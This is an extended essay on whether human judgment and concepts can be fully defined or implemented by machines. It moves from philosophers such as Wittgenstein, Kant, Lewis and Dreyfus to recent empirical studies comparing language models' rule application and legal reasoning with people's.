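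Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), looked for a feature that all games share. Chess has winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it doesn't win anything. Patience has no second player. Tennis takes skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes almost none. Wittgenstein found only overlapping similarities, which he called "family resemblances" because build, eye colour and gait recur in a family in the same way, although no single trait belongs to every member.

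Wittgenstein holds that we explain the word "game" by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are games. The person explaining it has no better definition, even for her own use.

Bernard Suits replied in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that games do have a definition. He proposed that playing a game means voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she accepts rules against this so that she can play golf. Whether Suits's definition covers ring-a-ring-a-roses is debatable. But even if he was right, people had used the word "game" competently for centuries before he defined it.

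Friedrich Waismann's *Verifiability* (1945) gives a reason to expect that no definition of an ordinary thing will ever be final. Waismann imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation, and an animal that looks like a cat but grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Nothing in people's present use of the words decides whether these things are gold or a cat. People could add a rule for each case, but they cannot foresee every case. Waismann called this "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness. A more exact rule would remove the borderline cases of a vague word like "heap", but a word like "gold" may have no borderline cases today and still be open to new ones.

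In cases that open texture leaves unsettled, a complete implementation has to match what people would or might decide, which a definition written in advance could not have specified. If nothing yet settles whether the radiating substance is gold, a machine cannot be wrong about it in the way it can be wrong about whether brass is gold. It can only differ from what people would decide when they met the substance, or from the range of decisions they might make.

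The psychological theory that people understand words through definitions has also done badly in tests. According to this theory, someone who hears "kill" breaks it down into something like "cause to die", so "John killed Mary" has a hidden structure that "John bit Mary" lacks. In *Against Definitions* (1980), Jerry Fodor, Merrill Garrett and colleagues asked people to rate how closely the words in such sentences were related. The ratings reflected known grammatical differences, such as the one between "John expected Mary to leave" and "John persuaded Mary to leave", but showed no sign of the hidden structure. These results do not rule out definitions that the method was too coarse to detect.

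A year later Fodor showed how hard it is to define even a simple verb like "paint." It can't just mean "cover with paint," because a paint factory that explodes and covers the bystanders doesn't paint them. Adding that a person must do the covering isn't enough either, because Michelangelo covered his brush with paint each time he dipped it, and he wasn't painting the brush.

### Where dictionaries run out

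Dictionaries do offer definitions, but they define words by means of other words. Consider a dictionary with five entries, ignoring grammatical words like "not" and "that":

- hot: not cold
- cold: not hot
- fire: something hot that gives light
- light: what a fire gives
- candle: a small fire for light

A reader who knows none of the five words cannot learn any of them from this dictionary. If she already knows "hot" and "light", she can work out "cold" and "fire", and then "candle". She needs at least two words because "hot" and "cold" form one loop and "fire" and "light" form another. Any other pair with one word from each loop would also work.

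Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Alexandre Blondin Massé and colleagues did this calculation for real dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016). They drew an arrow from each defining word to each word it helps to define, then repeatedly removed words that, like "candle", were not used to define any remaining word. About 10% of the dictionary remained. The smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others was about 1% of the dictionary, or roughly 500 words out of 50,000. As in the small example, many different sets would work.

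Definitions can supply most of a vocabulary, but only to someone who has already learned a few hundred words another way. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think people ground these words in their ability to recognise and categorise things through the senses, but the calculation shows only that these words cannot all come from dictionary definitions. It leaves open whether someone could learn them from seeing things, from a very large number of examples of use, or from both.

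### From "nobody can define it" to "nobody can build it"

People have concepts that they cannot define, so having a concept does not require being able to define it. Even if people do have complete definitions that they are unconscious of, a trained network could also have a definition that nobody can state, so this possibility gives no reason to expect people and networks to differ.

A better objection is that an engineer, unlike a child learning the concept of gold, needs a definition because she has to know what she is trying to make. This is true of hand-written programs but not of making things in general. A programmer who writes "if it is yellow and heavy, print 'gold'" implements only the conditions she managed to state. But shepherds bred herding dogs by keeping the puppies that herded well, without defining herding. Training a network on people's labels is similar, because the labelers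 only have to use the concept.

Fodor's own position shows that the two claims are independent. He held that most words have no definitions, and he was also one of the best-known defenders of the view that thinking is computation. He thought concepts were symbols in the mind's computations, and that the symbol for gold meant gold because of how it was connected to gold, without any list of conditions. He later doubted that computation as usually understood could explain all human reasoning, but not because words lack definitions.

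Functionalists still have to say what fixes the role of a concept if an explicit definition does not.

### Lewis's method on a small theory

David Lewis's answer was the method of replacing mental words with variables, which he set out in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and applied to the mind two years later. A small example shows how it works. Suppose that the whole theory of the mind consists of four claims:

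1. Seeing drops on the window causes the belief that it is raining.
2. Putting on a new suit causes the desire to stay dry.
3. That belief and that desire together cause the intention to take an umbrella.
4. That intention causes the person to pick up an umbrella.

The theory contains three mental terms, which the letters b, d and i can stand for: the belief, the desire and the intention. Write the four claims as one long statement, T(b, d, i). Next, replace the three terms with variables and say that something fits them:

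There are states x, y and z such that seeing drops on the window causes x, putting on a new suit causes y, x and y together cause z, and z causes the person to pick up an umbrella.

This sentence contains no words for beliefs, desires or intentions. Finally, define the three terms as names for whatever fits:

(b, d, i) = the one triple (x, y, z) for which T(x, y, z) is true

The belief that it is raining is then the first member of that triple. Each claim contributes to the result. If claim 3 were the whole theory, nothing would distinguish the belief from the desire, because claim 3 applies to both in the same way.

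The mental terms depend on one another, much as "fire" and "light" do in the small dictionary. The dependence is harmless here because the theory also contains words like "window", "suit" and "umbrella", which people already understand. These serve as the starting words, which a dictionary's reader has to learn some other way.

Real theories contain mistakes, so Lewis required only that inner states fit most of the theory. Suppose the theory has a fifth claim, that anyone who believes it is raining will say so when asked. A man who wants his rival to get wet looks at the drops and says that it's dry outside. His inner states fit the first four claims but not the fifth, and it would be absurd to conclude that he has no belief about the rain. If "most" means at least four claims out of five, six combinations are acceptable, the full set of five and the five possible sets of four. Lewis did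 not fix a number, and a state that fits about half the theory would be a borderline case.

On Lewis's account, a machine could have a belief without implementing its role completely. It could believe that it is raining even if parts of the usual role were missing, as they are in the man who lies. A complete implementation would have to include those parts too, or at least match the range of variation that people show.

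Lewis thought the theory consisted of platitudes about the mind that everybody knows, but nobody has ever written them all out. One might object that he only moves the problem, because someone now has to state the whole theory. Someone would need the full list to write down the definitions, but a system doesn't need it to fit the pattern, just as the man at the window doesn't need it.

### Putnam's case against his own theory

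Hilary Putnam, who had introduced the comparison between minds and machine tables, gave it up in *Representation and Reality* (1988). In one of his examples, an English speaker and a Thai speaker both believe that there are a lot of cats in the neighbourhood, even though they picture different animals as typical cats, know different things about cats and would draw different conclusions. The inner states involved in their thinking are therefore different. If functionalism is correct, some computational description should fit everyone who has the belief and nobody else.

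Putnam argued that no such description exists. The minds of possible believers can be organised in unlimited ways. When we decide that two of them believe the same thing, we interpret everything else they say and do, and we are charitable about their differences. A formula for "has the same belief as" would have to capture all the ways reasonable people interpret one another, and Putnam thought no formula could.

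He also argued that meaning depends partly on things outside the head. He could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, because other people in his community could tell the trees apart. A description of his inner states alone would not show which tree he meant.

If Putnam is right, Lewis's method cannot produce a definition of a belief in purely computational terms, but that does not prevent a computer from having the belief. Coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's records are all money, yet they share no physical property that other things lack. Mints can make coins without a physical definition of money. Similarly, the English speaker and the Thai speaker might each be running a program, even if no computational description fits all the programs that have the belief and no others.

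His argument does imply that developers could not confirm that a machine has a belief by looking for a standard pattern in its program. They would have to interpret the machine as people interpret each other. It also implies that if the role of a word like "elm" depends on experts and on trees, copying the inner program would not be enough to implement judgment, because the machine would also need the right connections to those experts and trees.

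### Stating a definition and using it

A concept's role includes its use, so a machine that recites a perfect definition may still have implemented very little of the concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests how often this happens. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to produce the rhymes, and then recognises that its lines do not rhyme.

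"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a question or two will expose the mistake. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives each possible example 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it does not, and calls the correct interpretation f*. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with f* everywhere. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do, it may answer everything in S correctly and still differ from f* elsewhere.

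Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models could use concepts they had defined correctly. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and graded the definitions. The models were right 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, produce new ones that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

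The models got about 28% of the classifications wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as a rate of 0.55 because they double the figure so that guessing would score 1. The failure rate was 40% for both producing and editing examples.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse. The post halves all three rates, although according to the paper's table only the classification figures were doubled. Its more serious objection is that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. They do show individual failures that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make, but without human scores we cannot tell how much larger the gap is in models. Some of the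 errors are also less clear than a failed rhyme. For psychological bias, behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and competent people might disagree about some of those labels.

The researchers also ran a test that does not depend on anyone else's labels. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, which reasons in steps before answering, did so in fewer than 2%. Yet o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another automated test, in which models answered new questions about a concept and then graded their own answers. Reasoning in steps evidently removed some kinds of inconsistency but not others.

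### Do newer models still show the gap?

Later studies have adapted the Potemkin test to other concepts and tasks. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) compared how ten models used 491 concepts when generating something and when evaluating it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.89 on average when judging their own single examples, but only 0.60 when they had listed several. If chance is one half, a score of 0.89 means they agreed with themselves about 94% of the time.

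But consistency did not make the models more accurate. On medical questions, the more self-consistent models were more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified. A model that misunderstands a warning sign in the same way when it gives advice and when it checks that advice will approve its own mistake. It uses the concept consistently but wrongly, like the person who always writes 5-8-5 haikus.

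In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) replaced familiar concepts with rules that the models had to discover. In each puzzle, taken from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of 400 public puzzles this way. The researchers also asked models to define each rule by writing a program for it, judge whether new pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The five models tested passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58% of the public puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new ones.

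Here, writing the definition was often harder than using the rule. On the new puzzles, the models wrote a correct program 6% to 25% of the time but found a suitable input 29% to 71% of the time. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a program has to work on many grids while a proposed input has to work only once. Still, the Potemkin study found the reverse, with models defining concepts better than they used them.

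Beger and colleagues also report that models' answers often conflict with correct rules the same models produced. When a model's program was right on the puzzle's examples but its answer to another task was wrong, the program's output matched that answer only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. Low agreement is unsurprising here, because a wrong answer can match the program's output only if the program contains a mistake that the examples did not reveal. The model also answered each task in a new conversation, without access to its program.

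Much of the gap looks like ordinary unreliability. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed all five tasks. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each task once, and in 20.2% when given the same task five times. Without the task of inventing a pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. So a model that fails to use a concept it has defined might often fail the same question on another attempt. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) also found that success with a rule on one grid poorly predicts success on the next. On similar puzzles with ten test grids each, Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles and all ten in 23%.

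*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) examined models in a simulated market where sellers compete over location. GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried it out in only one of 135. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and in one condition it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, at 26% each. Each condition had only 27 cases.

Models can also have trouble judging definitions written by others. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. The five models they tested were much better at rejecting the false versions than at accepting the real ones, and most looked for faults, or even invented them. The researchers had expected the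 models to accept the real definitions and miss the subtle errors.

Some of those rejections may have been reasonable. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that determines the structure and training of a neural network. Other kinds of learning program also have hyperparameters, so an expert could well call the official definition too narrow. Even a committee defining technical terms produces the kind of definition Kant described, good enough to tell things apart for some purpose and open to correction.

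### Terms that people leave open

For some concepts, a complete definition would make an implementation worse. People disagree about what counts as "hate speech" or who is "qualified" for a job, and arguing about such terms is part of how they use them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what can go wrong when a language model picks one interpretation of such a term although several are legitimate. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" asked ChatGPT about the books instead of having people review each one. In another of the paper's examples, a tutoring chatbot explained the green light in *The Great Gatsby* as though the novel allowed only one interpretation.

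People also settle the meaning of ambiguous terms, and often have to, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to three differences when models do it. Very many people use the same few models, so any tendency in how a model interprets terms spreads widely. Users are perhaps more likely to treat a model's answer as final than a friend's opinion. And when a court or a medical body settles the meaning of a term, it usually gives reasons, and other people can appeal or object. Their paper is a conceptual analysis with examples, so it does not measure how often models settle ambiguous terms or whether people in the same position would do so less often.

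If leaving a term's meaning open is part of its role in human judgment, then a model that always picks one reading leaves out part of that role, even if a competent person might give each of its answers. An evaluator could not detect this omission from a single answer, and would have to check whether the model's answers include other readings, questions about which one the user means, or notes that a case is borderline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute the problem to how developers train and deploy models, and do not think it is inevitable. A developer could make a content filter more predictable by giving it one fixed definition of "hate speech", but the filter could not then reflect reasonable disagreement about a post.

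## Can a system apply rules when no further rule says how?

Someone with a complete definition of a term still has to decide whether the term fits a particular case. A content filter's definition of "hate speech" doesn't specify which posts meet it, and a second definition explaining the first one's words would need applying too. Kant described this problem in 1781, and later critics of AI used versions of it to argue that a machine that runs on rules cannot have judgment.

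### Kant's regress

The *Critique of Pure Reason* (A132–134/B171–174) argues that however many rules we add, the last one must be applied without a further rule. Suppose a hospital has a rule that children with measles go into a separate room. A new doctor asks how to tell which children have measles, and the hospital gives him the textbook's description. He still has to decide whether the faint spots behind a child's ears are the rash in the description. The hospital could write a third rule about what counts as this rash, but he would have to apply that one as well.

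Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. A physician, a judge or a statesman may know the rules of the profession well enough to lecture on them and still apply them badly, either because he lacks the talent or because he has not practised enough on real cases. Kant thought that examples sharpen judgment, and compared them to the leading-strings that hold up a child who is learning to walk.

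If applying a rule always required consulting another rule, nobody could ever apply one. People do apply rules, so at some point they must do it without consulting a further rule. Computers do this too. A heating program might contain the rule "if the temperature is below 18 degrees, switch on the boiler". The processor's circuits are wired to compare the two numbers, so it doesn't look up an instruction on how to compare them. The regress of rules stops at the machine's wiring and at a person's trained ability, so by itself it does not show that people can do something machines cannot.

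Writing more rules cannot be enough. The heating system also needs a thermometer to turn the room's temperature into a number that the rule can use. To diagnose measles, a system must be able to recognize "a rash that spreads down from the face" on a child's skin, and no description of measles will give it that ability. Kant's remedy, practice on examples, looks more like training a network than writing a program, although he had in mind people who already had a talent for judgment.

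### Turing's traffic lights

Alan Turing considered a similar argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed the Turing test. He called it the "Argument from Informality of Behaviour". Drivers have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a faulty signal might show both at once. A driver may decide that stopping is safest, but this may cause a new difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write down rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

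Turing rejected one argument that people cannot be machines. In his reconstruction, a person who regulated his life by a definite set of rules of conduct would be no better than a machine, but there are no such rules, so people cannot be machines. This is invalid in the same way as arguing that every spaniel is a dog and Rex is not a spaniel, so Rex is not a dog.

Turing then looked for a valid version of the argument. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", which people can be conscious of and act on, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", which are laws of nature as they apply to a human body. Anything completely governed by such laws is a machine of some sort, and every machine is governed by them, so if people had no complete laws of behaviour, they would not be machines. But it is much harder to show that people have no complete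 laws of behaviour than to show that they have no complete rules of conduct. Scientists look for laws by observation, and failing to find them would never prove that there are none.

Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It took a sixteen-digit number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number nobody had tried. The program followed exact laws, but an observer who saw only its inputs and outputs would find no sign of them.

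Turing's reply leaves open the possibility that a complete implementation of judgment exists, but offers little encouragement to anyone who wants to obtain one. If observers can fail to work out the rules of a thousand-word program from its behaviour, they might also fail with a brain. Turing also noted that a system with complete laws of behaviour need not be a digital computer, so the premise that judgment is computable needs separate support.

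### Dreyfus on what a program leaves out

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied the argument to AI research in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI programs at the time consisted of facts and rules that programmers had written out. Dreyfus thought Turing's distinction did not help these programmers. The laws of physics may describe everything a driver's body does, but a programmer cannot use them to tell a program when to brake. Dreyfus argued that simulating the driver's brain and body from those laws would take far too much calculation. The programmers therefore needed rules of conduct, which are subject to Kant's regress.

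In the 1979 revised edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus used the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition, and a program could do the same. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A programmer who hears about the allergy can add a rule for it. She then needs another rule for when the allergy matters, which depends on whether goldenrod grows near the track, whether it is in flower and whether the vet has treated the horse. Ordinary rules hold only if everything else is normal, and there is no list of what "everything else" includes. Dreyfus argued that people notice the relevant fact without searching through everything they know.

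Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that rules belong mainly to the early stages of learning. A learner driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a number her instructor gave her, while an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the car. The brothers also asked a chess master, Julio Kaplan, to add up numbers read out at about one per second while he played very fast chess against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan still more than matched his opponent. This suggests that he was not choosing his moves by conscious calculation, though it doesn't rule out that his brain was applying rules without his noticing.

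Dreyfus's criticism was effective against hand-written programs, which tended to fail on cases their programmers had not foreseen. It applies less directly to neural networks. A network follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but none of them is about goldenrod or jockeys. In Turing's terms they are laws of behaviour. The network uses no rule of conduct to classify a picture, just as Kaplan used none to move a knight.

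The Dreyfus brothers recognised this in the 1980s, and raised a different difficulty. A network has to judge which new cases are similar to old ones as people do, and they thought that people's judgments of similarity depend on having human needs and a human body. They often told a story about a network that learned to distinguish photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs without them. The two sets had been taken in different light, and the network had learned to recognise the light. The story may be a legend, but the mistake is common.

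### Can anyone write down what kindness requires?

John McDowell made a corresponding argument about ethics in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). Someone who wants to be kind might adopt the rule that she should not say things that hurt people. But a doctor has to give bad news, so she adds an exception for information that people need. Then a dying man asks whether his estranged son has called, and the son has not. McDowell held that however subtle her rules become, there will be cases where applying them mechanically seems wrong to her. She need not have changed her mind, because her view of kindness never fitted a formula. Philosophers call this the uncodifiability of virtue.

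McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Repeating the rule does not help, since he thinks he is following it. Other people go on to 1002 because they share a training and a sense of what counts as the same, and no further rule stands behind that. (Saul Kripke's later puzzle about "quus", an operation that matches addition only up to a point, asks how anyone could tell which rule a calculator follows.)

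In a 1981 paper, McDowell went further, arguing that someone who does not share a community's moral outlook might find nothing in common among all the acts it calls kind if he had to describe them in morally neutral terms. If that is right, a machine would have no common feature to learn, because the pixels or text it receives are neutral descriptions.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Their argument starts from the way people acquire moral words:

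1. People learn a word like "kind" from a finite number of examples.
2. They then apply it to new cases and largely agree with one another, which cannot be luck.
3. Two acts that are alike in every neutral respect, including their circumstances, cannot differ in kindness.
4. If kind acts had no pattern in their neutral features, the examples would give a learner no guidance about new cases.
5. So there is a pattern, whether or not anybody can state it.

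A defender of McDowell can answer that the acts have kindness in common, and that a learner picks up on this. But she has to do so through what she sees and hears, so if her verdicts on new cases are reliable, something in those sights and sounds must guide them. A more promising answer is that the pattern may consist of overlapping resemblances, like those among Wittgenstein's games, which is hardly a pattern in the sense that moral theorists want. That may well be true, but a network can still learn from overlapping resemblances.

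McDowell could therefore be right that nobody can codify kindness, and a machine could still learn it. The pattern may be far too long to write out as a code, but finite human brains track it after finitely many lessons.

The reply does not show that a trained network will find the same pattern. Suppose a learner has to work out when someone breaks a rule, and only two things can matter, whether he violates the rule's text and whether he defeats its purpose. That gives four kinds of case and 2^4 = 16 ways of labelling them. She has seen only cases in which text and purpose agree. Her teacher said that someone who did both broke the rule, and that someone who did neither did not. Four ways of labelling fit everything she has seen. Someone might break the rule whenever he violates its text, whenever he defeats its purpose, only when he does both, or whenever he does either. These four disagree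 about the hard cases, in which he does one but not the other.

More features make this problem much worse. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of case, and a learner who has seen the right answer for 1,000 of them still has 2^24, or nearly 17 million, patterns to choose from. Any learner has to favour some patterns over others before the evidence settles which is right. Different people evidently favour similar patterns, and researchers have begun to use hard cases of this kind to test whether networks favour the same ones.

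### A guide dog in a restaurant

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It clearly excludes cars, but it is not clear whether it excludes bicycles or roller skates. Lon Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on what the rule is for. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule was meant to keep it out.

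In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested people and models on cases like these. In one, a restaurant owner posts a "No Dogs Permitted" sign to prevent interruptions by unruly pets. Four people then come in.

| Who comes in | Text of the rule | Purpose of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Joe, with his unruly dog | Violated | Violated |
| Derek, who is blind, with his well-trained guide dog | Violated | Not violated |
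| Bill, with his naughty monkey | Not violated | Violated |
| Steve, meeting colleagues over dinner | Not violated | Not violated |

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each person had broken the rule. Joe's and Steve's cases are easy to judge. Someone who goes only by the rule's text will say that Derek broke it and Bill did not, and someone who goes only by its purpose will say the reverse.

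Psychologists had already published these stories, so a model might have memorised how people respond to them. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote matching versions that were not online when the models were trained. In these, for example, Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog, and Paula brings a squawking parrot. The researchers recruited 120 people, of whom 115 gave complete answers and passed an attention check, and ran each of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 240 times. Each person or run rated sixteen cases, four for each of four rules, in either the published or the new version.

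Both text and purpose affected the ratings given by people and by all four models. Among people, a violation of the text raised the rating by about 3.1 points in the published stories and 2.8 in the new ones. The researchers had not expected a difference and can't say what in the new wording caused it. The effect of text was also smaller in the new stories for all four models, ranging from 2.6 to 3.5 points, compared with 3.1 to 4.2 in the published ones. The models also gave more weight to purpose in the new stories.

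These results make rote memorisation an unlikely explanation. They are weaker evidence that the models can apply rules in unfamiliar situations, because a service dog is similar to a guide dog, and law textbooks discuss one of the four rules, Hart's rule about vehicles, at length. The shared shift is intriguing, but among people it was small and only just statistically significant.

Four newer and cheaper models gave similar results. Nunes and colleagues varied the instructions and reversed the scale, so that 7 meant strong disagreement, to check whether the models merely tended to give certain numbers. They averaged the ratings for each of the 32 stories and compared each model's averages with people's. The median correlation was 0.91 and the lowest 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern.

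### The missing disagreement

People disagreed about the same case much more than repeated runs of GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus did. The standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings spread around their average, was 1.16 points for people, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus. The standard deviations for Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2, at about 0.7, were not reliably different from that for people.

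Nunes and colleagues had tried to remove this difference in advance by adjusting each model's temperature, the number by which a model divides its raw scores before applying softmax. If the scores for two answers differ by 2, the model gives the more likely answer 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 75% of the time at 1.8. For each model, they chose the temperature that brought its spread closest to people's, which was 1.8 for GPT-4o. The models' ratings still varied less than people's, and some models gave the same rating to a story every time.

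Suppose that half of a group rates Derek's case 2, because the sign was obviously not about guide dogs, and the other half rates it 6, because a guide dog is still a dog. A model that always answers 4 would match the group's average perfectly but no individual's rating. It would not implement the range of competent human judgments, because it would leave out the disagreement, which is a large part of how people argue about rules. It might still adequately implement a single person's judgment. The human figure measures only differences between people, because no participant was asked to rate the same story many times.

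### Hurried judges and slow reasoners

Earlier research found that time pressure changes how people apply rules. When people had to answer within 4 seconds, the share who said a rule had been broken rose by about 48 percentage points if its text was violated and by 39 if its purpose was violated. When they had to wait 15 seconds, the increases were 66 and 24 points. One explanation is that people's immediate response is moral, and they suppress it if they have time.

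When people have to decide quickly, they give less weight to a rule's text and more to its purpose. Telling a model that it has 4 seconds does not make it compute any faster, so Nunes and colleagues reasoned that a model that had mastered the concept would ignore the time limit, while one that had memorised the human results would reproduce the shift. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored the time limit. Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus gave less weight to the text when told to hurry, as people do, but did not treat purpose as people do. Of the newer models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the human direction, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave more weight to purpose when told to take their time, the opposite of what people do. These effects depended on how the instructions were worded, while the effects of text and purpose were stable.

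Nunes and colleagues conclude that being competent with a concept is different from responding as people do. That seems right, though the comparison is not quite fair to either side, because only the people were actually short of time. To find out whether a model that ignores the reminder is responding as a person would, researchers would have to show the same reminder to people with no time limit.

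The last experiment varied how much the models actually deliberated. Five models that reason in steps, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judged the stories at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Three showed no detectable change. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of the text fell from 0.79 to 0.69 as effort rose, on a scale where 1 would mean the text decided every case. An open model from OpenAI became slightly less likely to find a violation. In the few written traces the researchers examined, the models tended to reason from the text and rarely mentioned the purpose, even when only the purpose had been violated, but purpose affected the verdicts of every model.

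More steps of explicit reasoning made little difference to the models' verdicts, and a factor that seldom appeared in the reasoning still influenced them. This is roughly what Kant's regress predicts for anything that can apply rules. But with only 60 runs per model at each setting, the experiment could have missed small changes.

### Judges and models on the same cases

Courts have to apply rules to cases their drafters did not foresee, and some judges have started to ask language models for help. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026) mentions a federal appellate judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. A judge still faces Kant's problem when using the model, because the judge has to decide what to ask, which model to use and how much the answer should count. Pruss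 and Allen similarly argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that using a model to find the ordinary meaning of a law reveals the discretion involved rather than removing it.

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) had GPT-4o decide a case from an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes trial. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, which was also the pattern among law students. The judges responded more to sympathy than to precedent, but with only about eight judges per version, the size of that effect is uncertain.

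Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

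Their second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 with an experiment that Klerman and Spamann ran with 61 federal judges in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). The judge has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies to a car accident. Suppose the accident happened in Kansas and both parties live in Nebraska. A court in Wyoming follows a fixed rule and applies the law of the place of the accident, so it should choose Kansas law. A court in South Dakota follows a more flexible standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which here points to Nebraska. The experiment varied the court, the location of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic, for a total of eight versions.

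GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50% each. A score near 50% could come from guessing, but a judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would also score 50%, being right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case.

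This time sympathy did not noticeably affect the judges either. They followed the law somewhat more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains that the two doctrines differ in content as well as form, so judges who seem to prefer a fixed rule may just prefer the law of the place where the accident happened.

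### Better judgment, or a failure to reproduce it?

A system could judge better than a person and still fail to implement that person's judgment. If Ben multiplies 12 by 13, forgets to shift a row and gets 48, a calculator that answers 156 is better at arithmetic but doesn't reproduce what Ben does. Likewise, we would compare GPT-5 with what federal judges actually do to tell whether it implements their judgment, and with what they ought to do to tell whether it judges well.

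GPT-5 clearly fails to imitate the 61 judges as a group, because about half of them would have decided differently. It is less clear whether GPT-5 fails to imitate an individual judge, because each judge decided only one version of the case. The 52% rate of following the law could mean that every judge is about as likely to follow it as not. Such a judge would follow it in all eight versions about once in 190 attempts (0.52^8 ≈ 0.005). But the rate could also mean that about half the judges always follow the law in such cases, and GPT-5 might then be a good match for one of them.

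In their first study, Posner and Saran mostly prefer the judges' decisions to GPT-4o's. They call the apparent weakness of human judges "actually a strength", because people can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided much as students did, so anyone who ranks it above the judges must also think students make better judges than professionals. This second argument isn't strong, because professionals can be better judges overall and still be worse than students at ignoring a defendant's charm.

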